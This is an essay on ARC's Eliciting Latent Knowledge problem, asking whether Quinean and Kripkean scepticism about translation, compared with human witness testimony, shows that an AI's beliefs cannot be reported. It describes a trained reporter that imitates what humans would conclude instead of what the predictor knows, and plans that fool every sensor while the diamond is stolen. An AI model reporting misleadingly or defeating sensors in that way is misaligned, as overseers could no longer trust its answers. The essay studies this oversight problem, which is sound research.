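# Does scepticism about translating an AI's beliefs prove too much? The comparison with human communication

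## The question put to the machine, and the doubt that it has a right answer

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that humans cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the problem. It assumes that a question such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" has a right answer, which a machine could give from its own picture of the situation. Several well-known arguments in the philosophy of language cast doubt on that assumption. If these arguments are sound, there may be no fact about which human sentence correctly translates a machine's internal state, and then a question about what the system "really believes" has no right answer. But the same arguments seem to apply to people, who routinely get useful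 answers when they ask each other questions.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues begin with a toy example, the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond from thieves. Its many sensors and actuators (the parts that a computer can operate) combine in ways too complicated for the owner to manage, so the owner has an AI system operate them. The owner can see the room through a camera.

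The central part of that system is the predictor, a model that takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record if the SmartVault carries out those actions. People watch some of the predicted videos and judge how good they look. The developers train another model to imitate those judgements, and the system then searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted video scores well.

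The weak point is that people judge a plan by its predicted video, which could look the same whether the plan locks a burglar out or lets the burglar leave a fake on the pedestal and take the real diamond. The owner could install more cameras that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is a sensible precaution but don't want to rely on it, because a capable enough system that searches for good-looking footage may find a plan that gets past all the sensors at once.

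Still, the predictor got the video right. If it forecasts a picture of a diamond *because* a fake will be on the pedestal, the swap has to show up somehow in the calculation that produced the forecast. To get at that information, the developers can give the predictor a second output, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, and train that output to answer human questions from the predictor's internal states. If the reporter answers "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the owner can reject the plan without knowing how the theft would have worked.

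### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

To train a reporter, the developers need questions whose answers they already know. Nobody knows the answer when a plan fools everyone, so they would have to start with easy cases. They could have a weak AI control the actuators, so that any tampering is clumsy and a person can follow everything from the video and the list of actions. They would then have to hope that a reporter that does well on those cases still answers truthfully in the hard ones.

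To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. This is a network of variables with probabilities attached, in which an arrow from "a robber enters" to "the alarm sounds" means that the alarm depends on the robber. Anyone who knows the values of some variables can calculate the probabilities of the others' values. Christiano and colleagues admit that real neural networks are much messier, but they see no reason to expect the mess to make an honest reporter easier to train.

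A direct translator takes the predictor's conclusions about the vault, converts them into the human's variables and answers from those. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video alone, and gives that answer. The two answers are the same whenever a person can tell what happened. The training set contains only such cases, so both reporters score perfectly, and there are no errors to push gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors) towards either one. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them and is scored as correct, while the direct translator is penalised for giving the right answer.

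The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only in cases like the pair in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The camera shows a diamond on its pedestal in both cases, but in one of them the diamond is gone. The human simulator answers "yes" in both, while the direct translator answers "yes" when the diamond is there and "no" when it is gone.

Christiano and colleagues go through a long series of remedies, none of which works in the worst case. One is to have a human operate the vault, try to fool a human observer, and then label the case, since the operator knows what the trick was. This defeats a reporter that imitates the observer, but not one that imitates the best reasoning any human could do. Such a reporter would catch the human tricks and still miss a plan that depends on physics no human understands. Another remedy is to penalise complicated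 reporters, in the hope that a direct translator, which needs only something like a dictionary, will be simpler than a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, and for a large enough predictor it may well be more complicated than the model of the human. In 2021 Christiano still put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%.

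### Positions in space and the robber's pack

The predictor may not represent the world in the same way as the human. If it did, direct translation would only require looking up an entry and reading it out. In this literature, an ontology is the set of objects, properties and variables that a mind or model uses to represent the world, and an ontology mismatch is a difference between two ontologies. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

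Christiano and colleagues give a simple case. Suppose the human tracks the diamond with a single variable, whose possible values include "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a separate variable for every position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that position. No single variable in the predictor gives the answer to "Where is the diamond?", so the direct translator has to compute it. It finds the positions that contain diamond, checks which of the human's options they fall under, and sets the human's variable to that option.

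Let P(x, y, z) be what the predictor puts at position (x, y, z), and let V be the set of positions inside the vault. The human's variable takes the value "inside the SmartVault" when P(x, y, z) = diamond for some (x, y, z) in V. If the diamond's coordinates lie within a robber's pack, the variable takes the value "inside a robber's pack" instead.

So translation between two ontologies can be easy even when they look nothing alike. But the example makes translation easier by letting the predictor's variables take the value "diamond", already a human word for a human category, and by assuming that the translator can tell where a pack begins and ends. A predictor that tracked something stranger than labelled positions would need a more complicated function. Christiano and colleagues assume that one exists but can't say precisely what it should do.

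### Whether there is a right reporter at all

Training may give developers a human simulator when they wanted a direct translator, and most of ARC's work on ELK is about this problem. Another worry is that there may be no single correct translation to find. Suppose that two functions both turn the predictor's internal states into human sentences and both fit everything anyone could check, but they disagree about what some particular state means. There may be no fact that makes one of them the translation and the other a mistake. If there is such a fact, developers may find it very hard to discover, but better data or cleverer penalties could in principle lead them to it. Without one, no amount of data will help, because the phrase "the direct translator" does not pick out one reporter.

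Christiano and colleagues mostly avoid this doubt. They believe there should be some "correct" reporter, and they restrict themselves to plain questions whose answers would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world. They do not formally define knowledge, but list informal signs that a system knew a better answer than it gave, and leave the final decision to human judgement. For instance, the system can predict how people use the relevant words, and some feature of its computation varies reliably with the thing in question and causes its good predictions.

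This seems fair enough for their purposes, since they study blatant failures, in which the diamond is gone but the reporter's answer is that it's there. A determined sceptic will not be satisfied, because a feature that varies reliably with the diamond varies just as reliably with anything that always accompanies the diamond. It isn't obvious that the list settles which of these the feature is about.

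The sceptic's arguments come from three American philosophers of the twentieth century. W. V. O. Quine argued that linguists could write rival manuals for translating a foreign language, all consistent with everything its speakers are disposed to say and do, and that no fact would make one manual the right one. Hilary Putnam argued that one can systematically change what the words of a language refer to without changing whether any sentence is true or false. Saul Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, set out a sceptical argument that nothing about a person's past behaviour or state of mind settles whether the person means addition by "plus" or some other rule that agrees with addition in every case so far.

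Quine's claim, at least, is stronger than the claim that it is hard to find out what somebody means, although all of these claims are easy to read that way. Quine's depends on a distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy.

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence does not show which hypothesis is true, though one of them may be. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. An onlooker can rule out six oranges but cannot tell whether the person bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. There is still a fact about what is in the bag, and anyone who looks inside will see it.

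Indeterminacy means that no fact, known or unknown, settles the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* gives Quine's example of two sentences about a war in the 1950s, "If Caesar were in charge he would use the atom bomb" and "If Caesar were in charge he would use catapults". They seem equally plausible and cannot both be true, but on Quine's view there is no reason to think that either states a physical fact. A. W. Moore's *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* separates indeterminacy from underdetermination by considering pairs of incompatible accounts that fit all possible evidence. The choice between two such accounts is merely underdetermined if some fact makes one true and the other false, and indeterminate if no fact does.

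The video does not establish whether the diamond is in the vault, but a person who walks in can find out. The training labels do not establish which reporter the developers have, but that question also has an answer, because the two reporters behave differently once the tampering is good enough. The sceptic about translation, by contrast, holds that even if we knew the diamond's true location, every number inside the predictor and every calculation it performed, there would still be more than one way to turn the predictor's internal states into human sentences, and nothing would make one of them correct.

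In 1968 Noam Chomsky asked Quine, roughly, why translation should be any worse off than other theories. Every theory goes beyond its evidence, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* reconstructs Quine's reply as saying that translation has this ordinary problem and a further one. Once people have settled on a theory of nature, that theory fixes all the facts about tables and trees, but rival translations remain compatible with it. Quine also held that if the physical facts do not settle a question, there is no fact that settles it. Someone who rejects this last premise, and thinks that there are facts about meaning over and above the physical ones, can grant Quine the rest and still call translation merely underdetermined.

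A predictor is an unusually good test case for this dispute because developers can read every number in it and rerun any calculation as often as they like, which nobody can do with a brain. But they can read the numbers without understanding them, and a pattern nobody has noticed yet might favour one translation.

Quine, Putnam and Kripke were all writing about human language, so the objection is that their arguments prove too much. If they show that no human sentence is the right translation of a predictor's internal state, they show the same about what a human witness believes and says. But people plainly do learn things by asking one another, so either the arguments contain a mistake or their conclusion is too weak to make the question put to the machine ill-posed.

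Philosophers have made a similar complaint about Quine's view that translation between people is indeterminate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Searle (1987) as an example of those who find indeterminacy absurd or take it for an extreme scepticism about whether people ever understand one another. Quine rejected the charge. He judged communication from the outside, by "smoothness of conversation", by how often people can predict one another's reactions, and by whether what they say is coherent and plausible. People pass that test every day, whether or not there is a single correct translation of their words. The test is less reassuring for the owner of the SmartVault. A human simulator gives exactly the answers that a person watching the video would find plausible, so until someone checked the vault, conversation with it would go smoothly even if the diamond were missing.

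## A witness's report: the objection stated as an argument

Suppose somebody steals the diamond and the case comes to court. A cleaner who looked into the vault at noon testifies that the diamond was already gone. One suspect can prove that he was on a plane until two o'clock, so the court releases him. Nobody else in the courtroom saw the vault that day, but what they learned from the cleaner was good enough to act on.

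If the sceptical arguments about translation show that the owner of the SmartVault can't ask the predictor where the diamond is, they seem to show that the court couldn't have learned this from the cleaner. In steps:

1. If the sceptical considerations are sound, nothing settles which human sentence translates the predictor's internal state.
2. Those considerations use no premise that is peculiar to machines.
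3. So, if they are sound, nothing settles what the witness said either.
4. But the court learns from the witness that the diamond was gone by noon, and it could not do so unless something settled well enough what she said.
5. So the considerations are unsound, or they are too weak to do any harm.

A lot depends on how we read "settles". On a strict reading, something settles what the cleaner said only if exactly one translation of her words is correct. On a looser reading, it is enough that all the correct translations agree on the question at hand, which for this court is whether the diamond left the vault before noon. The conclusion has two halves because Quine, Putnam and Kripke all attack the strict kind of settling, while the court needs only the loose kind.

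Suppose the correct translations of the cleaner's testimony disagree about whether the diamond was there at noon. Then the court was not justified in releasing anyone because of that testimony. But the court clearly did learn something from it, so the sceptic's reasoning must contain a mistake. Now suppose the translations agree about whether the diamond was there, and differ only over questions no lawyer would ask, such as whether "the diamond" stands for a diamond or for the sum of a diamond's parts. Then the sceptic may be right without undermining the court's decision.

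Having more than one correct translation could be harmless in court but still cause problems in the SmartVault. All the correct translations of the cleaner's sentence could agree about the diamond while the correct translations of the predictor's state disagree, perhaps because the predictor doesn't divide the world into things like diamonds. The objection therefore carries over from the witness to the machine only if the sceptical considerations are roughly as damaging in one case as in the other.

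### Whether it matters who is speaking

The claim that the sceptical considerations apply equally to people and machines resembles one that defenders of morality use against moral sceptics. Jonas Olson, in *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory* (2018), calls the moral version the Parity Premise. It says that if moral reasons are irreducibly normative (roughly, if no description of how things are can capture their "ought"), then so are reasons for belief. A sceptic who rejects moral reasons because they are irreducibly normative would have to reject reasons for belief too.

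For meaning, the best support for parity comes from the philosopher Paul Boghossian, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) quotes. Boghossian said that no one can be a sceptic about the meanings of words without also being a sceptic about the contents of thoughts. The content of a sentence or a belief is what it represents as being so. He reasoned that the sceptical arguments rely only on features of content, not on facts about the things that have it. One such feature is that content divides an unlimited number of possible uses of a word into correct and incorrect ones. So the arguments apply to anything that people say has content.

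Boghossian was comparing sentences with thoughts, but his reason also applies to comparing people with machines. Anyone who asks what a predictor's internal state means treats that state as having content.

Most differences between people and machines have nothing to do with translation. To deny parity, someone has to find a difference that gives people what the sceptic claims is missing. For example, some philosophers answer Kripke by saying that meaning something by a word is a primitive state, which nobody can explain in terms of behaviour or brain processes. Someone could add that only minds have such states, so the cleaner's words have a settled meaning and the predictor's states do not. But a person who takes this view has already rejected the sceptical argument as it applies to people. Their case against the machine then rests on the claim that machines lack the primitive state, which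 needs independent support.

### If nobody means anything

A more stubborn sceptic could accept that nothing settles what the cleaner said and conclude that the court only seemed to learn from her. Few philosophers want to accept that conclusion. Kripke's imaginary sceptic concludes that the whole idea of meaning "vanishes into thin air", but Kripke himself calls this "incredible and self-defeating".

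George Wilson distinguished two conclusions that are easy to confuse here. The basic sceptical conclusion is that no facts of the sort the sceptic was looking for make a speaker mean one thing rather than another. The radical sceptical conclusion is that no one means anything by any expression. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the basic conclusion but rejects the radical one. Someone who says that the court learned nothing because the cleaner's words had no meaning needs the radical conclusion.

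Irrealism about content is the view that there are no facts about what sentences and thoughts represent. Boghossian argued in "The Status of Content" that this view is incoherent, not just implausible, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his collected papers, *Content and Justification*. The charge is easiest to follow by looking at the two ways an irrealist might try to keep talking about meaning.

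An error theorist holds that every sentence of the form "the cleaner meant that the diamond was gone" is false but that such sentences are useful. J. L. Mackie took a similar view of morality, holding that moral claims are false but help people to cooperate. To explain the usefulness, the error theorist might propose the rule that we say Jones means addition by "plus" only when Jones's answers agree with everyone else's often enough. People who follow this rule can pick out the grocers who will count out five apples in the usual way. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the error theorist has also denied that there are any facts about who is following which rule, so on this view there are no facts about whether people follow this one.

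A non-factualist holds that sentences about meaning aren't meant to state facts. Perhaps they have another use, as "Let's write a fugue!" is used to express a plan. But a sentence with a use has conditions for using it correctly. One proposal is that Glenn says "Let's write a fugue!" correctly if he plans to write a fugue. A rival proposal is that he says it correctly before a certain future date if he plans to write a fugue, and after that date if he plans to write a novel. Nothing Glenn has done so far rules out the rival. To rule it out, the non-factualist would have to find a fact about Glenn or his community that fixes the right condition, but a non-factualist about meaning denies that there are such facts.

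These arguments have force, but "incoherent" may be too strong. Barrio, in *Trascendentalismo, contenido semántico y verdad*, argues that Boghossian's argument is invalid, because a person can call sentences true and still hold that they have no contents. On some views, calling a sentence true is only a roundabout way of asserting it. A determined sceptic can also object that her view sounds absurd because the charge of self-defeat describes it in terms of rules, correctness and content, the vocabulary she wants to give up.

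She would then need new words to replace "said", "meant" and "testified" when describing what changed in the courtroom when the cleaner spoke. Something did change, since the court released the right man. If she can describe the change, developers could use the same words to say what they want from a reporter, and they would still face the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, stated in different terms. If she can't, she can't explain why people call witnesses.

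The self-defeat argument works only against people who deny that anything has content. It doesn't work against Quine, who thinks that there is always more than one correct way to translate words, not that they are meaningless. It also doesn't work against someone who is sceptical only about machines, because her view allows her own words to mean whatever she needs them to mean. Against her, the objection has to rely on parity between humans and machines.

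### How much of a speaker's meaning a hearer needs

The remaining reply is to grant that nothing uniquely settles what the cleaner said, but deny that the court needed it to be uniquely settled. Whether this works depends on what testimony requires.

Burge's influential *Content Preservation* (1993) starts from Descartes's remark that someone working through a long proof can't hold every step in view at once, and at the end has to rely on remembering that the earlier steps were in order. Burge treats memory in such cases as purely preservative, meaning that it carries an earlier conclusion forward without adding support of its own. He thinks understanding another person works in much the same way. On his view, a hearer is entitled to accept an intelligible claim that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to.

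Pollock (2023), in *Testimonial knowledge and content preservation*, calls the general picture the Content Preservation Model. If the speaker testifies that p, the hearer must come to believe exactly p. Most philosophers who write about testimony assume something like this, and it's easy to see why. A newspaper reader who believes that the diamond was gone by noon can pass a challenge back to the reporter, who can pass it to the court, which can pass it to the cleaner, who looked. If the content changed along the way, the reader would no longer be relying on what the cleaner saw.

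If this model is right, the argument about the witness needs the strict reading of "settles". The cleaner's sentence must have expressed one content, which the court then believed. Indeterminacy would rule this out, because there would be no single content to preserve.

But Pollock argues that ordinary conversation doesn't meet this standard even if we set Quine aside. The minimal content of "There is milk in the fridge" is roughly what the words express with very little help from context. Speakers and hearers share it easily, but it is true even if the only milk is a dried smear on the ceiling of the fridge, so the hearer learns nothing useful from it. The speaker meant something much richer and more useful, something like "There is enough fresh milk for your coffee." The hearer has to reconstruct this from her own background assumptions, which never match the speaker's exactly. Pollock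 imagines a speaker who thinks milk stays fresh in the fridge for ten days and a hearer who thinks it lasts three. If the milk is five days old, what the speaker meant is true and what the hearer understood is false.

So the content that people reliably share is usually trivial, while anything more informative usually changes between speaker and hearer. Pollock looks for content that is both informative and reliably shared, and doesn't find it. Anders Schoubye and Andreas Stokke propose that what a speaker says is an answer to the question under discussion. If engineers are asking which material could survive a space shuttle's heat and dust storms, an engineer who says "Steel is strong enough" is saying that steel could survive them. That still leaves open how thick the steel may be, and whether it has to last ten seconds or twenty years. Building those details into the content makes it more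 informative, but also makes the hearer less likely to recover exactly the same content.

The cleaner's testimony is imprecise in the same way. "Gone" could mean gone from the pedestal or gone from the building, and "noon" depends on whose clock she used. A lawyer can ask her what she meant, and Pollock allows that people speak more explicitly in law than elsewhere. But each answer also needs interpreting, and some philosophers of language doubt that anyone can put a whole thought into words.

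Several philosophers, including Anne Bezuidenhout, conclude that communication doesn't require an exact match. In *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) she criticises Burge's claim that the processes behind verbal communication only preserve content. On her view, success comes in degrees, and the hearer's interpretation only has to be similar enough to what the speaker had in mind.

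Similarity alone won't give the hearer knowledge. Pollock discusses an example from Andrew Peet, in which Sally says she is hungry and her friend Matt replies, "There isn't any food." He might mean that none of the food is his, that there is none he is willing to share, or that there is none Sally likes. Sally may choose a reading that happens to be true, but she could easily have chosen a similar one that was false. Peet thinks her belief is therefore too unreliable to be knowledge. So if hearers can gain knowledge without an exact match, something else must make their interpretations reliable. Pollock is hopeful about recent attempts to say what that is, but leaves the question open.

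C. A. J. Coady's defence of testimony is useful here because it draws on Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's. Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to work out a completely unfamiliar language from what its speakers say and when they say it. The interpreter can't begin without assuming that the speakers are mostly right about their surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists Coady's argument as one from the comprehensibility of testimony. Roughly, if we can understand what people report, most of it must be true, because we couldn't interpret reports that had no connection with the facts.

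Now Davidson agreed with Quine that there will always be rival interpretations of a speaker's language and no objective way to choose between them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A defence of testimony that relies on his method can hardly require a unique translation. It requires only that the cleaner's reports come out mostly true on whichever acceptable interpretation the court adopts. (Pollock counts Coady among those who believe in content preservation, which sits awkwardly with this.)

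### What survives every translation

Pollock and Bezuidenhout's work does not by itself show that testimony can work despite indeterminacy, because they describe a mismatch between two definite contents, the speaker's and the hearer's. Quine's sceptic denies that either the speaker or the hearer has a single definite content, and so will ask which contents are supposed to resemble each other.

We can state the point without assuming definite contents. Call a translation of the cleaner's sentence acceptable if it fits every fact the sceptic allows to count. The court can learn from her exactly what follows from all the acceptable translations. Suppose that, on every acceptable translation, her sentence is true only if the diamond left before noon. Then the court can conclude that it did, without choosing among the translations.

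Pollock discusses a related proposal by Martín Abreu Zavaleta that when a speaker means one thing and the hearer understands another, information still passes in whatever the two contents have in common. Pollock has two worries about using this as a theory of testimony. Neither party can tell exactly what the contents share, so the hearer will believe more than she is entitled to. And the overlap can shrink each time somebody passes the story on. Both worries apply to the courtroom. Nobody there can list the acceptable translations, and if the court asked the cleaner something delicate, such as whether the empty pedestal looked disturbed, it might go beyond the overlap. The danger seems small for a question as coarse as whether the diamond was there.

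The same reasoning applies to a predictor. Suppose there are a dozen equally good ways to translate its internal state into English, and the diamond is gone in all of them. The owner can reject the plan without choosing among them. But if the diamond is gone in seven and safe in the other five, the question has no right answer, and the owner can't use the translations to judge the plan. So a general proof that there is always more than one acceptable translation doesn't show that people can't learn from a machine. The sceptic would have to show that the translations disagree about the things people need to ask about, which for Christiano and colleagues are plain matters such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

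Pollock also considers a shortcut in which the hearer decides to believe whatever the speaker meant. Her belief would then have exactly the right content, but she couldn't use it, since she wouldn't know what followed from it or what would count against it. The owner of the SmartVault can already do the same by believing that things are just as the predictor represents them, but he still won't know whether to call the police.

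### The right man, by luck

In 1976 Brian Loar described a case which suggests that even agreement about the facts isn't enough for understanding. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. The same man is giving an interview on television, but neither of them recognises him. Smith says, "He is a stockbroker", and means the man on television. Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train. Jones now has a true belief about the man Smith was talking about, but he has misunderstood Smith.

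Loar took this to show that it matters how the hearer thinks of the man. Bezuidenhout and others made it a condition of successful communication that speaker and hearer think of the thing in sufficiently similar ways. Onofri, in *Loar’s Puzzle, Similarity, and Knowledge of Reference*, argues that this condition is too strict. A hotel security guard sees on camera that someone is following a guest, and texts the guest, "You are in danger." The guest saw the same footage a moment earlier, but the picture was blurred and he decided that the man being followed was somebody else. The guard thinks of the guest as the man in the video, but the guest doesn't think of himself that way. He still understands the message perfectly well and leaves the hotel.

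Onofri thinks Jones was lucky. He had the right man, and perhaps good reason to think so, but only because the two men he took to be different were the same man. The same pattern appears in Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified true belief but is right by accident. Most philosophers don't count such a belief as knowledge. On Onofri's account, a hearer understands only if she knows which thing the speaker is referring to.

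This makes it harder to do without determinate content. If nothing settles what the cleaner's word "diamond" refers to, the court can't know what it refers to, and Onofri's condition, as stated, isn't met. Someone who accepts indeterminacy would have to loosen the condition, perhaps by requiring only that the court's belief and the cleaner's testimony be non-accidentally about the same thing under every acceptable translation. That seems possible, but it goes beyond what Onofri defends.

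Loar's case also fits the SmartVault fairly well. On an ordinary day, the owner asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and a human simulator answers "yes". The owner takes this to be what the predictor has worked out, but it is what a person watching the video would conclude. The two conclusions match, just as the man on television is also the man on the train. The owner therefore has a true belief but has misunderstood the answer.

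### Companions in guilt

Philosophers call this style of defence a companions-in-guilt argument. As Hallvard Lillehammer's encyclopedia entry, *Companions in Guilt Strategy*, describes it, someone doubts one set of claims because they have a troubling feature, and the defender replies that another set, which hardly anybody doubts, has the same feature. Most of the literature is about ethics, where the doubted claims are moral and the companions are mathematical or scientific. Christopher Cowie's *Companions in guilt arguments* (2018) presents the strategy as the claim that we should reject an argument for moral scepticism if it would also lead to an implausible scepticism about something else.

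Here the companion is human testimony. In *Companions in guilt*, Lillehammer quotes Renford Bambrough's complaint that the moral sceptic is "partial and selective in his use of an argument of indefinitely wide scope". The same complaint applies to someone who uses Quine's argument to doubt translations of the predictor's beliefs but still trusts a neighbour's directions.

Pointing out a likeness to something familiar doesn't always make a claim less doubtful, as an example from Lillehammer shows. Suppose somebody claims to have discovered girds, which are silvery birds with gills that weigh about 500 grams. Pointing out that some vegetables also weigh 500 grams doesn't help, because nobody was worried about the weight. Pointing out that fish have gills doesn't help much either, because gills are expected on an animal that lives in water but puzzling on one that spends its life in the air.

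The lack of a unique translation could be like the gills. It may be harmless between two people who have similar senses, similar needs and a common language, but a serious problem between a person and a predictor. This possibility doesn't affect the objection's claim that the sceptical arguments are unsound if they would stop the court from learning. It could undermine the objection's other claim, that the arguments are too weak to do harm, because that claim assumes that what is harmless between people is also harmless between a person and a predictor.

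Lillehammer also warns in the entry that a likeness can spread doubts about the accused to the companion. Someone impressed by Quine might conclude that courts learn less than they suppose. Pollock has shown, after all, that the usual picture of testimony is shaky for reasons unrelated to machines. But it would take an extraordinary argument to show that the court didn't learn when the diamond went missing, and none of the sceptical arguments is more certain than the claim that it did.

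Cowie makes another criticism, that some of these arguments are either unsound or redundant. Applied to the witness, the criticism might be that we can't be confident the cleaner and the predictor are alike in the way that matters unless we know what gives the cleaner's words their meaning. If we knew that, we could check directly whether the predictor had it, and we wouldn't need the comparison. Lillehammer replies to the general charge that a comparison can still teach something to people who aren't philosophically omniscient, because it can help them work out where a feature causes trouble and where it doesn't. This seems right here, since there is no agreed account of what gives words their meaning.

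### A mistake somewhere

Even a successful argument of this kind shows only that the sceptic has made a mistake, not where the mistake is. Zeno argued that a runner can never finish a race because he must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. Anyone who has seen a runner finish a race knows that this argument is wrong, but explaining why takes a good deal of mathematics.

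We can wait to find the mistake in Zeno's argument, since every runner finishes in the same way, but our verdict on the machine depends on where the sceptic's argument goes wrong. Perhaps the sceptic's mistake is to demand a unique translation when learning from others never required one. In that case the argument fails for the predictor as well as for the cleaner. Or perhaps the sceptic has overlooked something that fixes the meaning of the cleaner's words, such as the years she has spent among diamonds and among people who call them that. Then the argument fails for the cleaner, but someone still has to find out whether the predictor has anything comparable. We can't tell from the objection alone which of these is right, so we still need to examine the sceptical arguments one at a time.

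Even if parity held without exception, the comparison could show at most that eliciting latent knowledge is as well-posed a problem as finding out what a witness knows. Nobody might be able to solve it, even so. For example, the cleaner may be lying even if everyone agrees on what her words mean.

Courts and theories of testimony both have ways of dealing with that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes reductionists, who think we must base trust in testimony on perception, memory and inference, from anti-reductionists such as Burge, who treat testimony as a source of justification in its own right. A reductionist would have the owner look at the reporter's record. But the record covers only cases that people could check, and a human simulator gets all of those right. Burge would let the owner accept an intelligible claim unless there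 were stronger reasons for doubt. A human simulator's claims are intelligible, but knowing that training may have produced one gives the owner a reason for doubt.

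## Quine's field linguist and the neighbour who speaks English

Quine's argument starts from a thought experiment he called radical translation. A linguist has to write a translation manual for a language no outsider has ever learned. She has no interpreter or dictionary, so she must work from what people say and what is happening around them when they say it. Quine (1992), in *Pursuit of Truth*, calls the language Jungle. He admits only behavioural evidence about what its words mean, arguing that a child who learns Jungle has nothing else to go on.

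### What the linguist does

A rabbit runs past and a native says "Gavagai". The linguist would have said "Rabbit" in his place, so she writes that down as a guess. To test it, she says "Gavagai?" on other occasions and sees whether he agrees. She also has to guess the signs for yes and no. One clue is that people will agree to a sentence in any situation in which they would have volunteered it. If she gets the signs wrong, her later work will go badly and she will have to guess again. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, she settles on "Evet" for yes and "York" for no. She points to a rabbit of another colour and hears "Evet", then points to an owl and hears "York".

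Quine describes this evidence in terms of stimulation, which is the set of sensory receptors that fire in a person on a given occasion. A sentence's stimulus meaning for a speaker consists of the stimulations that would lead the speaker to assent to it and those that would lead the speaker to dissent from it. In Quine's early work, the linguist looked for an English sentence with the same stimulus meaning as the native's. He later gave up comparing stimulations between people, since the linguist and the native share no nerve endings and small differences in anatomy ought not to matter. In his later account, the linguist imagines herself in the native's position and asks what she would say there.

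Quine calls "Gavagai" an observation sentence. Like "It's raining", it is true on some occasions and false on others, and competent speakers who witness the occasion agree at once about which it is. Most sentences are not like this, because what people say usually depends more on their plans and memories than on what is in front of them. To translate these, the linguist picks out recurring bits of speech, pairs them with English words, and guesses at a grammar that joins them. She prefers guesses that give the natives sensible beliefs and a grammar that children could learn. Sometimes she can make the beliefs more sensible only by complicating the grammar, and Quine sees no hope of a rule for how to balance the two.

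### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

Even if the linguist has correctly translated the sentence "Gavagai" as "There's a rabbit", it doesn't follow that the word "gavagai" refers to rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on the rabbit, and a rabbit stage, which is a short stretch of a rabbit's life. A native whose word referred to rabbit parts or rabbit stages would say "Evet" on exactly the same occasions.

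Asking the native doesn't settle whether "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits or to their parts, because the linguist must first translate the Jungle expression for "is the same as". Suppose she points to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that gavagai. On her translation, the answer "Evet" suggests that the word refers to whole rabbits, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But a colleague who thinks it refers to rabbit parts can translate the same expression as "is part of the same rabbit as", and he also expects the native to say "Evet".

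Counting doesn't settle the matter either. Two rabbits have many more than two parts, so a native who sees two rabbits and says what sounds like "two gavagai" seems to be counting whole animals. The colleague can translate the phrase as "parts of two rabbits". Each manual fits everything the natives say, as long as its entries change together:

| Manual | "gavagai" | "is the same as" | "two gavagai" |
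|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | rabbit | is the same as | two rabbits |
| Parts | undetached rabbit part | is part of the same rabbit as | parts of two rabbits |
| Stages | rabbit stage | is a stage of the same rabbit as | stages of two rabbits |

Philosophers still disagree about whether this always works. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor looked for cleverer questions that would expose the odd manuals. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that a translator can always make a further adjustment, though the result may look contrived.

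### Words and whole sentences

The rabbit, parts and stages manuals disagree about a word but agree about when the sentence "Gavagai" is true. Quine called this the inscrutability of reference, and later thought "indeterminacy of reference" would have been a better name. He regards it as almost trivial, because changes in how we interpret the words of a sentence can cancel each other out. (He has a general recipe for such changes, a relative of Putnam's, on which a cat's name can refer to the whole universe apart from the cat.)

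Quine's indeterminacy of translation is the stronger claim that rival manuals can translate the same Jungle sentence into English sentences that nobody would treat as interchangeable. Quine points out that "Gavagai", which became the symbol of this claim, doesn't illustrate it, because its translation as a sentence is secure.

In *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, Gregory gives a deliberately exaggerated example of what the stronger claim would allow. Two linguists who have worked on opposite sides of a village talk to the same native, each using a different translation manual. The conversation goes well, but when they compare notes afterwards, one thinks it was about the native's religion and the other thinks it was about particle physics.

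Quine's argument for the stronger claim starts from two theories of the world, A and B, that agree about everything anyone could observe and differ about the rest. Suppose both linguists believe A and have matched all the observation sentences of Jungle with English ones. One decides that the natives also believe A, while the other decides that they believe B, which she finds a strange belief. Nothing in the natives' behaviour counts against either decision. Quine thinks there are facts about translation only where the physical facts settle them, so he concludes that there is no fact about which theory the natives hold.

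Robert Kirk objected that this argument either relies on the argument about "gavagai" or fails. Matching the observation sentences leaves both A and B open. To conclude that there is no fact about which is right, one must also assume that correct translation requires nothing more than matching observation sentences, and anyone who assumes that has already accepted indeterminacy.

Quine admits that there are no real examples of rival translation manuals, because nobody is going to translate the same unknown language from scratch twice, but philosophers have invented some. Massey's manual swaps affirmation with negation, "and" with "or", and "all" with "some", so that it contradicts the ordinary manual on every sentence. It works only if the natives are denying the sentences they volunteer, and Quine sees no reason to suppose that they are.

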